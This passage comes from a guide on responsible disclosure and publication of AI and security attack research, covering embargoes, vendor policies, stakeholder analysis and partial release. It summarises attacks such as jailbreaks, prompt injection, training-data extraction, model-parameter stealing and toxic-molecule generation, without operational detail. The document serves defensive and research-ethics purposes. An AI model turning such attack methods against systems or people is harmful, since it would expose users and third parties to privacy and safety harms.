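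Other fields have had the same difficulty. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

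The argument is weaker for attacks on a service that one company controls. In the podcast episode *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025), the hosts say that attacks by Carlini, who specialises in breaking machine-learning systems, made OpenAI turn off some features.

Control by one company still does not guarantee a fix. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, report slow progress over a decade even on simple problems, such as stopping small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. Carlini compared such defences with cryptography in bits of security, where each extra bit halves an attacker's chance of success. Cryptographers expect about 128 bits. By his account, the best defences for image classifiers offered about one bit, meaning they worked half the time, until an attack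 paper reduced that to zero. Software can be unfixable too, for example when its maker has gone out of business. Where a weakness lies and who can change it therefore seem to matter more than whether the research is about AI.

Shevlane and Dafoe also expect large technology companies to discover many relevant insights themselves, which would make publication less useful to defenders. This is plausible for Facebook, their example, but less so for small defenders.

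### The case for releasing working attacks

One such defender is the team behind Glaze, a University of Chicago tool that makes slight changes to artworks so that image generators cannot learn the artist's style from them. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) defeated such protections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. In its response, the Glaze team first tested its own version of one of the attacks. The attackers then shared their code, which produced better images than the team's version had, so without it the team would have underestimated the attack.

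Defenders may have a growing need for real attacks to test against. According to Rando and colleagues, people increasingly improvise attacks on language models, and defenders cannot search automatically for the strongest ones. A defence has not been tested well if it has faced only the attacks its designers thought of.

Releasing code also exposes defences that never worked. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence, accepted at a leading security conference, whose evaluation code contained a bug. When Carlini changed one line, the protected model's accuracy fell to 0%. A reader with only the defence's paper could have doubted its figures but could not have run that test.

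People who trust a protection that later fails can end up worse off than if they had never had it. In the Security Cryptography Whatever interview, Carlini imagines a cautious artist who would have kept pictures offline but uploads them because a tool is supposed to protect them. A year and a half later, the training algorithms have changed, the protection fails, and the pictures are public. He accepts that the tool does no harm to an artist who would have posted the pictures anyway. If researchers cannot fix a weakness, he would at least like people not to be "surprised by attacks", so they can take the risk knowingly.

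State hackers and criminal groups do not answer to ethics boards, so Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) worry in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* that defenders could fall further behind if ethics rules stop researchers from exploring or disclosing certain risks.

Those who favour restraint can accept most of this. The Glaze team needed the attack code, but the researchers who wrote it could share it with them without publishing it. Carlini's artist needs to know that the protection fails, and the paper can establish that without the code. The argument for public release is strongest when the researchers cannot tell who the defenders are, or when outsiders have a serious reason to doubt the result.

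### The case for restraint

If no fix exists, publication helps attackers but leaves defenders with little they can do. Shevlane and Dafoe make this argument most fully, and OpenAI acted on a similar concern when it held back GPT-2. Carlini answers that a warning is still useful because people can change their behaviour even when nobody can repair the system.

Whether defenders can act on a disclosure depends on timing. Hönig and colleagues point out that an improved version of a tool like Glaze would still leave all previously protected art vulnerable. Their warning helps artists decide how to handle future pictures, but the attack still works on those already online. Shevlane and Dafoe are sceptical of the phrase "let the users decide for themselves" in such cases, because users may have a problem with no good solution.

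Withholding a model also means that misusing it takes more skill. Gokaslan's replica of GPT-2 showed that two students could rebuild a withheld model, and opponents of restraint took this as proof that partial publication was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe respond that pointing to the most capable wrongdoers is cherry-picking, and that researchers should consider all of them. The replica showed that withholding GPT-2 would not stop people like the students, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would have misused a ready-made copy but would never have built their own.

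Support for restricting release is often strongest when defenders can use the extra time. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting the Claude Mythos model to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". The head start is valuable because defenders can use it to repair software. Restricting a general method of deanonymisation would achieve much less and would have no obvious end date.

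### List the people affected

Arguments about "attackers" and "defenders" can leave out people who are neither. A stakeholder analysis lists everyone who can affect the research or be affected by it. Davis and colleagues distinguish direct stakeholders, such as study participants, people whose records are in the data, and the research team, from indirect ones, such as users of the affected system, vulnerable groups and the wider public. They recommend starting the list when the team sets its research goals and revisiting it as the design changes. Who is at risk depends on the subject of the study, while the research method determines how the harm could reach them.

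One of the guide's worked examples is a tool that tests the network software inside small connected devices. The direct stakeholders include the people who maintain that software, and the indirect ones include the companies that build it into products and the people who use those products. The analysis identifies two risks. Attackers could exploit the reported flaws before anyone patches them, and they could run the tool on other products to find new flaws. A patch deals only with the first risk, so the team has to decide separately about the flaw reports and the tool. The guide classes adversaries as direct stakeholders in one account of this example and as indirect in another, so the label probably matters less than listing them.

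Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, suggest how to proceed from the list, in a process they call ethics modelling:

1. For each stakeholder, identify what the decision could affect, such as their privacy, health or income.
2. For each possible decision, record the benefits and harms, and the rights it would support or violate.
3. Do this once on the assumption that no attacker appears, and again on the assumption that one does.

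For the decision to release the forum study's code without its data, a short version might look like this.

| Stakeholder | If no attacker uses the code | If attackers use the code |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | Little changes for them | Attackers may identify them, though they never agreed to take part |
| Other people who post under pseudonyms | They get better evidence of how weak pseudonyms are | Attackers may identify them from posts they can no longer remove |
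| The forum's operator | It can test its protections against the real method | It faces more scraping and may lose users |
| Other researchers | They can check the result and build on it | They may find forums less willing to cooperate |
| The research team | It gains credit | It faces blame and possibly legal claims |

Most of the benefits are in the middle column, and most of the harms are in the right-hand column. The people who could lose the most have no say in the decision. A team that considered only itself and its reviewers would miss this.

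### When consequences and duties disagree

People can reach opposite decisions from the same complete table. With consequence-based reasoning, they add up the benefits and harms and choose the option with the best total. People who use duty-based reasoning start from what people owe one another, and may rule out an option even if its total looks good.

Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Computer Security Research, Moral Dilemmas, and Ethical Frameworks*, illustrate the conflict with a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The device extends patients' lives by an average of ten years. About 85,000 people in the United States have one, and doctors are still implanting the surplus stock. Researchers discover a flaw that nobody can patch. To simplify the case, Kohno and colleagues stipulate that nobody will ever exploit the flaw and that the security field would learn nothing from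 it.

If the researchers disclose the flaw, some patients will live in fear and others will have the device removed and die sooner. They should keep quiet if the choice is judged by its consequences, but disclose if it is judged by duties, because patients have a right to make informed decisions about their own bodies, even if most would rather not have known. Readers who answered an informal poll were split.

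In another scenario from Kohno and colleagues, thieves post the records of a company that matches job applicants with employers. Many applicants publicly ask for every copy to be deleted, but a research group still has one and could use it to find out whether the company's AI system is biased. This time, consequence-based reasoning favours the study, since it could help far more future applicants than the theft harmed. Duty-based reasoning forbids it, because the researchers would be using the applicants merely as a means of helping others. They would also have to keep the data after publication in case the company challenged the results, which would prolong the violation.

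A duty-based analysis thus favours openness about the implant's flaw and restraint with the job applications. Kohno and colleagues designed these cases to have clear answers, but real cases are messier. If disclosing the flaw led to attacks on patients, for instance, a duty-based analysis would also have to consider those patients' rights. Kohno and colleagues advise researchers to analyse a decision under both frameworks and publish the reasoning, especially where the answers conflict. They also warn against choosing a conclusion first and then finding a framework to justify it.

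For the forum study, both approaches favour withholding the profiles, because releasing them could cause serious harm and the users never consented. They could lead to different decisions about the code. Someone weighing consequences might release it if that would speed up a defence enough to outweigh the harm, but someone reasoning from duties might object to exposing some forum users to protect others.

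### An invented example

A rough calculation shows which facts the consequence-based answer depends on. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a team publishes its paper and has to decide whether to release the code with it. Let

- N = 500 be the number of attackers who could use the released code,
- M = 50 be the number who could rebuild it from the paper,
- R = 6 weeks be the time they need to rebuild it, and
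- D = 26 weeks be the time until a defence is in place that stops the attack completely.

Count harm in attacker-weeks, where one attacker-week is one attacker able to act for one week. If the team releases the code, the total is 500 × 26 = 13,000. If it withholds the code, 50 attackers can act for the last 20 weeks, which makes 1,000. Withholding therefore prevents 12,000 attacker-weeks. In general, as long as R is shorter than D, the benefit B of withholding is

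$$B = ND - M(D - R) = (N - M)D + MR.$$

The first term, (N − M)D, comes from attackers who cannot rebuild the code and accounts for 11,700 of the 12,000. The second, MR, comes from delaying those who can and accounts for the other 300.

If rebuilding takes only six hours, the value of the delay falls from 300 attacker-weeks to about 2, but the total benefit hardly changes, because 450 attackers still cannot rebuild the code. However, AI agents that made rebuilding this fast would probably also make it possible for less skilled people, so the third row of the table raises M to 450.

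The calculation so far also leaves out any benefit defenders might get from the code. The last column covers the case where public release brings the defence forward from week 26 to week 20.

| Attackers able to rebuild | Rebuild time | Attacker-weeks if the team withholds the code | Benefit of withholding, if release does not speed up the defence | Benefit of withholding, if release speeds it up |
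|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 weeks | 1,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| 50 | 6 hours | 1,298 | 11,702 | 8,702 |
| 450 | 6 hours | 11,684 | 1,316 | −1,684 |

When most attackers can rebuild the code in hours, withholding it loses about nine-tenths of its benefit. If defenders also need that code, withholding it does more harm than good.

The team could instead give the code only to the defenders. If this also brought the defence forward to week 20 and the code did not leak, the total would be 700 attacker-weeks in the first row and about 8,984 in the third. Both are better than the 10,000 from public release with the faster defence, though the third is better by much less.

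If no defence will ever exist, D has to stand for something else, such as the time until another group publishes a usable tool. Shevlane and Dafoe would object, because this brings back the argument about other groups, which they want to exclude.

### Which inputs a team can measure

Rebuild time is the easiest input to measure. The team can give the paper, without the code, to a capable colleague or an AI agent and record how long they take to build a working version. AI agents can already rebuild some published methods from the paper alone, so the team should repeat the test with a current agent shortly before release. The team can also estimate the skill needed to run the code by asking a non-specialist to try.

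A company that controls the affected system can give a date for a defence, although it may miss it. If the weakness is in people's habits, any date is a guess. How much the code speeds up the defence is usually a guess too. The Glaze team's comparison of its own version with the original is useful evidence that the code matters, but it does not show how many weeks the code saved.

The number of attackers is the least reliable input. Kohno and colleagues note that researchers often cannot know whether adversaries already have the knowledge, how likely they are to discover it, or whether publication would make them more comfortable using what they already know. The calculation also treats all attackers as equally active and all victims as equally harmed, although one violent stalker may do more harm than a hundred curious neighbours.

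A team can try a range of values for each guess and check whether the decision changes. In the invented example, with the faster defence and a six-hour rebuild, withholding stops being worthwhile once about 385 of the 500 attackers can rebuild the code. The team then only needs to judge whether the real number is likely to be above or below that level.

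## Notify those who can act before publishing

Defences take time to build, so the people who could build one need to hear about the flaw before attackers do. The usual way to arrange this is coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), an international standard written for vendors, covers how they should receive reports and announce fixes. ISO confirmed the standard in 2024 and marked it for revision in September 2025. CERT/CC's online guide is more useful to a research team because it also covers the reporter's side, including what to do when disclosure goes wrong.

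### The procedure

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* distinguishes five main roles. The finder discovers the flaw, the reporter tells the vendor, the vendor prepares a fix, the deployer installs it, and a coordinator helps when the others can't manage alone. A research team is normally both finder and reporter. A company that runs its own chatbot is both vendor and deployer, so flaws in the chatbot are the easiest to deal with because nobody else has to install the fix.

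The team first works out who can fix the flaw, which may not be the company whose name is on the product. A flaw in a shop's chat assistant, for example, could be in the shop's own code or in a language model it rents from another company. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) recommends that application makers either forward reports of such flaws or tell researchers which models they use. Until they do, reporting to both companies is sensible.

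The report has to let the vendor reproduce the flaw. CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* asks for the exact version affected, how the reporter found the flaw and with what tools, and either working code or instructions. A report about a model should also state how the team accessed the model, with the date and settings, because the same model may behave differently on a website, through a programming interface and inside another company's product. It should also give the number of attempts and successes, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

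Unlike most software vulnerability reports, a report of a privacy attack is often most convincing when it includes somebody's personal data, but sending that data to a vendor discloses it to one more party. In the forum study, the team could demonstrate the attack on its own test accounts or on volunteers and keep the real matches out of the report.

Next, the team and the vendor agree on an embargo, the period during which they keep the details to themselves. The team should count backwards from its planned publication date. To post a paper on 1 June after a 90-day embargo, it has to report the flaw by 3 March, or by 17 February to leave room for a two-week extension. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an embargo is a courtesy to the vendor unless the parties have signed a binding agreement. It ends at once if attackers are already using the flaw,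 and everyone should then publish whatever advice they have.

The team that reported a flaw should check the fix before publishing. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, has several times received a first patch that was incomplete or introduced a new flaw. With a hosted model, the reporting team should rerun the original attack and then try variations, since a filter may block only the exact prompts in the report. It should also save dated outputs before it reports anything. Users of a hosted service usually can't see which version they are using, and once the vendor has fixed the flaw, outsiders may be unable to reproduce the original result, so the saved outputs may be the only evidence left for reviewers.

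Finally, the team and the vendor publish, ideally on the same day, with advice for users. How much technical detail to include is a separate decision, which can differ for the paper, the code and the data.

### Where the 90 days come from

The customary 90-day embargo comes from company policies. In February 2015, Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90-day deadline to all its security research. It called this deadline "middle-of-the-road", citing 45 days at CERT, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at ZDI, a programme that pays researchers for the flaws they find.

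Before Project Zero set deadlines, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed (Project Zero, 2019, updated July 2025). By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time, counting a short grace period. A university team should not expect the same success, because some vendors, as Project Zero understands it, have put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline.

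Project Zero's current rules give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor ships a fix in that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes immediately, unless the vendor has committed to a fix within the following 14 days. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Google has extended the deadline in only ten cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors.

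Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help in the short term. Its reports usually cover one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. This argument does not apply well to much machine-learning research, because a prompt that makes a chatbot produce forbidden material is already a complete attack that anyone can paste. If a deadline passes without a fix, a team with such a prompt can still publish the finding, but it has more reason than Project Zero to withhold the working example.

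### What changes when the flaw is in a model

Coordinated disclosure works best with one vendor, one product and a patch. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes a case with none of these. CERT/CC had issued a notice that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, are vulnerable to inputs designed to make them misclassify. Another paper from the inventors of gradient descent would not repair any deployed system. Developers who use the method could act, but nobody has a list of them, and outsiders often can't tell whether a product contains such a classifier.

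Even when the team can list the vendors, telling all of them makes a leak more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of n recipients has an independent probability p of leaking the report during the embargo. The probability of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among 30 recipients is 45%. If a shorter embargo halves each recipient's chance to 1%, the total falls to 26%. CERT/CC therefore recommends considering shorter embargoes when many parties are involved. But slower vendors may not have a fix ready when a shorter embargo ends, so the team has to choose between publishing on a set date while those vendors are still exposed and waiting longer with a greater risk of a leak at an unpredictable time.

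A developer that publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters) for anyone to download can later release a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies or the models that others have built from them. An embargo still helps companies that run the model as a service, because they can add filters or switch versions, but it does not stop anyone from using an old copy. Project Zero allows 30 days for installing patches on the assumption that users want them, whereas an attacker with an old model has reason to avoid the patch.

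Fixes for models are also often partial. A programmer can typically identify and remove the cause of a software bug, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine-learning model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states. A vendor may reduce an attack's success rate from 60% to 5% and reasonably call that a fix, but the attacker may then try twenty times as often. The team and the vendor should therefore agree early on what counts as fixed, and the team's paper should give the success rate before and after the fix.

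### What AI vendors accept

Whether a vendor will treat a report as a security matter depends on its disclosure policy. Piao and colleagues made the first systematic study of how these policies treat AI flaws. They took 264 distinct vendors from nine AI-related product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each vendor's policy in standard contact files, on bug bounty platforms (which pay researchers for reports) and on the web.

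Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel for 96 of the 264 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text from those 48 policies into 422 excerpts and classified them by subject. They also used archived pages to trace 205 AI-related changes to the policies between 2018 and August 2025.

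The table shows how many times the policies listed some common types of flaw as in or out of scope. Prompt injection means planting instructions in the text a model receives, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's guardrails, the measures that make it refuse or block harmful requests.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
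| Extracting a model or its parameters | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoning the training data | 6 | 1 |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Although the counts are small, they show fairly clearly that vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that expose data or the vendors' own models, and are much less willing to accept complaints about what a model writes. A privacy researcher will therefore do better to describe the data an attacker can obtain than the prompt used to obtain it.

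A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. The coding-tool company Cursor fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection, although its policy did not mention AI. The study also had no access to private bounty programmes or vendors' internal testing. Its figures measure what an outsider can find out before reporting a flaw, not how vendors respond to reports.

### Whether a guardrail failure is a vulnerability

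The exclusion of jailbreaks reflects a real disagreement. The reasons in Google's policy are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that completely preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI similarly argued that problems with model behaviour are not standalone flaws it can fix directly. Other vendors told researchers that the behaviour was expected, had no measurable effect on security, or could not be reproduced consistently.

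Google's first reason is convincing when someone tricks a chatbot into being rude to them, but much weaker when the guardrail exists to protect a third person. If a jailbreak gets a model to identify whoever wrote an anonymous post, the victim is the writer, who took no part in the session. The second reason is a good argument against paying a bounty for every new jailbreak, but the vendor still benefits from knowing which ones work.

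Anthropic expanded its bounty programme to cover failures of its safeguards, although participation was by invitation only. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue that software procedures do not fit flaws in machine learning, and propose a separate process for them. Longpre and colleagues also define a flaw broadly, as any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anybody intended harm.

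Whether a vendor classes a flaw as a security problem affects where a team reports it and whether the team gets paid, but not whether the vendor can act on the warning. Eight vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues, including OpenAI and GitHub, had a separate, unpaid channel for AI problems outside their security programmes. CERT/CC advises vendors to treat out-of-scope reports as in scope whenever they can fix the flaw. A team should report through whatever channel exists and keep a dated copy, even if it expects a refusal.

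### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

Researchers whose findings affected several developers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them. They usually had to report to several places, each with its own form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and only two included a question about whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the same flaw.

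Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that they presented in 2026 after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could somebody with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The answers to the first two questions determine which further questions appear. A yes to the third question stops the normal process and directs the reporter to specialised authorities, because even possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal.

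The required fields cover the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how reliably it occurs, the people affected, the policy it violates, supporting files, session identifiers that let the developer find the relevant logs, and the reporter's publication plans. The full version has up to 30 fields.

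The reporter can download the finished report and send it privately, in which case FLARE-AI doesn't have to store anything. The system can also suggest recipients based on the reporter's answers. If the report names a model, it suggests the model's developer. It also suggests coordinators such as CERT/CC for security flaws, and incident databases for harms that have already happened. The reporter selects from the list, and the system sends each recipient a copy in a format that the recipient's software can process.

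Longpre and colleagues include a sample report on a real 2024 attack that recovered some of the parameters of OpenAI models. It lists the affected models, the accuracy of the recovered numbers and a plan to publish within 30 days, and outlines the method. The question about existing harm is marked yes, which seems wrong for a research demonstration. If the designers' own example is debatable, recipients will have to check how reporters classify their findings.

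FLARE-AI makes it easy to notify many parties, which increases the risk of a leak. By default, Project Zero shares its reports only with the vendor, because it has seen wider sharing cause leaks and slow down patches. A team could combine the two approaches by sending the full report only to developers who can act during the embargo, and then to public databases on the day of publication. FLARE-AI's design also lets databases receive less detail than developers. Longpre and colleagues had commitments from several recipients when they published, but they had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

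### Legal protection for researchers

Reporting a flaw can expose researchers to legal action, because it tells the vendor that they have been attacking its product. Safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers from such action if they acted in good faith and followed certain rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI but in only 18% of the others. A team should read the clause before it starts testing, because the protection may cover only the listed products and methods.

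Proposals to widen this protection mostly extend what software researchers already have. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends safe harbour for people who test AI systems by attacking them, as long as they follow agreed good-faith rules. It also recommends standard report templates and centres that forward each report to everyone affected.

Legal protection for researchers was still incomplete in 2026. Longpre and colleagues describe US copyright exemptions that permit some security research on protected systems, and initiatives by the European Union and the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) to protect researchers who use authorised disclosure procedures. But they call safe harbour essential for future policy and say that a reporting system does not settle questions of liability. Much of researchers' protection still depends on what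 each vendor promises.

A vendor can promise not to sue researchers, but it cannot waive the rights of the people whose data they collected. In the forum study, the team would still be answerable to the users and to data protection authorities even if the forum offered a generous safe harbour.

### Three precedents

In July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that they could make ChatGPT output text from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and withheld the attack until 28 November, 90 days later, when they published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They distinguished between the exploit and the underlying vulnerability. OpenAI could block the kind of prompt they had used, but the model would still have memorised the text. The embargo gave the company time to block the prompt but probably not to fix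 the memorisation, so publication could not wait for a complete repair.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked more cooperatively with vendors on the attack in FLARE-AI's sample report, which they published in March 2024 as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They told the services they knew to be vulnerable and obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting the final layer of two of its models. They then confirmed the result with OpenAI and deleted the extracted data, the most sensitive artefact. They published the method only after OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The paper gave the internal dimensions of the two older models but, at OpenAI's request, withheld GPT-3.5-turbo's dimension indefinitely. Outsiders could still check the method without that number, which makes this a good example to follow for attacks on a single company's service.

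The dispute over Glaze and similar tools for protecting artists' images had no comparable solution. Hönig and colleagues published their attack in June 2024. No embargo could have protected the pictures already online, and a long one would have done harm, because artists would have kept posting pictures, believing the tools worked. If they had posted, for illustration, 1,000 protected images a day, a 90-day embargo would have added 90,000 vulnerable images.

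Publication also had a drawback, since it revealed to would-be copyists that the images already online were usable. A short embargo seems the best compromise in such a case because it gives the toolmaker time to prepare a warning for its users.

### When the vendor does not answer or nobody can fix the flaw

Vendors sometimes ignore reports. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and colleagues, who reported that hidden characters in text could mislead several commercial language systems. Boucher's group received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

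CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive if the reporter has tried repeatedly to get in touch, at least two weeks have passed without an answer, and either the agreed embargo has expired or, if the parties never agreed on a date, six weeks have passed since the vendor's last reply. The reporter can then publish or ask a coordinator to try reaching the vendor. Vendors often go silent because their priorities have shifted, so CERT/CC recommends sending a final notice before publication, possibly with a draft. This sometimes reveals a technical misunderstanding in time to correct it.

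If the vendor replies but declines to act, the reporter no longer has to coordinate with it. Project Zero publishes its report in such cases, with its own assessment of the vendor's response. It reasons that a vendor who says a bug is not a security problem has no grounds for keeping it secret. If a vendor is cooperating and has a good explanation for a delay, CERT/CC suggests extending the embargo.

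These rules cover only the team's duties to the vendor. The team also has duties to the people an attack could harm, who had no part in the vendor's decision. A vendor's refusal is therefore a good reason to publish the finding, but not to release personal data or a ready-made tool with it.

When nobody can fix the flaw, the team should look for people who can reduce the exposure. For the forum study, these include the forum's operator and the company whose language model does the matching, which could try to detect and refuse requests for such matching. The team should set the length of the embargo by how long they need to act, and a few weeks may be enough. A coordinator can help reach companies the team does not know about. Publication will reach others, as CERT/CC expected when it issued its notice on classifiers.

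The warning should include steps users can still take, such as deleting old posts or leaving identifying details out of new ones. The team can publish that advice with the evidence that the attack works, while keeping the profiles and matches private.

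## Choose a form of release between everything and nothing

Once a team has listed its artefacts, weighed the risks and warned those who can act, it still has to decide what to do with each file. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, spell out the options under the headings of content, distribution and timing. A team can make each choice separately:

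- What to release: a system that anyone can run, one that others can modify, source code, training data, trained models, or only a paper, in more or less detail.
- To whom: the public, anyone whose request the team approves, people whom an auditor has cleared for material at a given level of risk, or a circle of trusted research groups.
- When: at once, on a set date, after a regular review of the risk, after an event such as another group publishing the same method, or in stages of increasing power.

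Whichever files the team restricts, the announcement alone can help people who had not thought of the attack. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard. Keeping quiet would reduce the hazard but also take pressure off companies to build a defence.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also warn that two releases can be harmless separately and dangerous together. If the forum team releases its matching code without the profiles, but another group has already published scraped profiles, an attacker can get both. A team should check whether similar material is already public before it relies on holding one piece back.

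### Release the test without the attack

A team can publish the test questions, the correct answers and the scoring script, but withhold the attack program that finds the answers. Reviewers can then recompute the scores from the attack's saved outputs and run other systems on the same questions. But they cannot confirm that the attack produced those outputs, so they would miss a mistake in the attack, such as training on the answers.

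*Where on Earth?* (2025) is a precedent from photo geolocation, the task of working out where somebody took a picture. It offers test images for measuring how well general AI models do this, and its stated purpose is evaluation, not applied geolocation. The researchers kept only public items that reveal the true location and contain no identifying information, and they removed the metadata. Reviewers lose little from this form of release because the systems under test are general models, not a purpose-built attack. It also protects less than it seems to, since people can use a good test to improve an attack.

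*Not Where You Think* (2026), a study of the same threat, plans to release only identifiers, annotations or evaluation metadata for images that would be inappropriate to redistribute. Reviewers with an identifier can fetch the image from its source, and an owner who deletes it there also removes it from future tests. The test set therefore shrinks over time, which makes later scores hard to compare with earlier ones. The forum team could not use this form of release because an account's identifier leads straight to the account.

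Researchers can also release an attack's code without the trained model. *PIGEON* (2023), which describes a system that predicts where a photograph was taken, kept the weights private and released the code "for academic validation". Reviewers can compare the code with the paper, but they have to retrain the model to confirm its accuracy. Elaasar and Lopes chose the same arrangement for their text inverter, and it has the same limits.

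Such a restriction also loses value as other tools improve. By October 2026, *Not Where You Think* had shown that general reasoning models can locate ordinary photographs from their visual content alone, so a stalker has much less need for PIGEON's weights. Not everyone in the field was as concerned. *GeoLocSFT* (2025), another geolocation paper, marked a question about safeguards as not applicable, on the grounds that its methods posed no high risk of misuse.

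Withholding can work for longer when few people have the skill to rebuild a system. The researchers behind Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in live video, did not share their code. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that after three years nobody had turned the method into an easy-to-use product. This is weak evidence because nobody knows what would have happened if the code had been public.

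### Publish the finding without the dangerous details

A paper can report what an attack achieved while leaving out the outputs and settings that would let someone use it. Urbina and colleagues, at a drug-discovery company, did this in their work on toxic molecules. They took a program that designed drug molecules and penalised predicted toxicity, and reversed the scoring so that it rewarded toxicity. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), the work was presented at a 2021 conference whose invited speakers often think beforehand about how their own technology could be misused.

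*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) recounts that the program generated tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new structures that the model predicted would be more toxic. The team synthesised none of them and withheld operational detail when it published the result as a warning.

Readers could check part of this by reasoning. The change was simple enough for a specialist to find plausible, and the results included the nerve agent VX, which suggests that the search had reached the right area. But readers could not check the other structures or their predicted toxicity.

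The weakness of this form is that a capable attacker may need only the general idea. Urbina's team used publicly available data, so a chemist with the right software could probably repeat the work from a short description. Withholding the structures kept a ready-made list from people without that expertise. Readers could still learn how easy the change was, which was the point of the warning.

Abstraction can also fail by staying too close to the original. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied how well language models infer personal facts, such as age and income, from people's Reddit comments. They printed only synthetic comments, but kept the core content close to the real ones so as not to mislead readers. Rewording a comment prevents people from finding it by searching for the exact sentence, but a friend or colleague may still recognise the person if an unusual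 combination of facts survives. A team should therefore change the facts as well as the words, and tell readers it has done so.

### Replace real people's records with synthetic ones

Staab and colleagues withheld their full dataset of 5,814 comments from 520 real profiles, which they had labelled themselves over about 112 hours so that no contractor would see it. They released their code, their prompts and 525 synthetic examples. Reviewers could run the whole procedure on these examples, but they could not confirm the main result, that the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time on real profiles.

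The examples were a limited substitute for the real comments. Staab and colleagues had derived them from one-to-one conversations, which do not read like a public discussion. They had also used real comments as prompts for some of the examples, so details might have carried over. Before publication, they gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google access to all their data, which made the warning more convincing but also shared real people's comments with those companies.

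Other researchers had few alternatives. The only comparable public datasets usually covered one or two attributes, and researchers often had to rebuild them from pointers to Twitter posts. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, therefore built SynthPAI, a substitute that uses no real records:

1. They had GPT-4 write 300 profiles, each with eight attributes and a writing style, and checked them by hand.
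2. They gave each profile to a language-model agent and let the agents discuss topics in 103 simulated Reddit threads. The prompts asked for comments that reflected the profile without stating the attributes outright.
3. GPT-4 labelled what a reader could infer from each comment, and a person reviewed all 7,823 comments and corrected the labels.
4. They kept a profile's label only where it matched the attribute originally assigned to that profile.

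They then tested whether the result could substitute for real data. Forty people judged whether single comments were real or synthetic. The judges recognised 830 of 1,000 real comments but only 208 of 1,000 synthetic ones, so they were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because half of SynthPAI's comments have 69 characters or fewer, and a short comment offers few clues. Judging single comments also reveals little about whether a whole profile is realistic.

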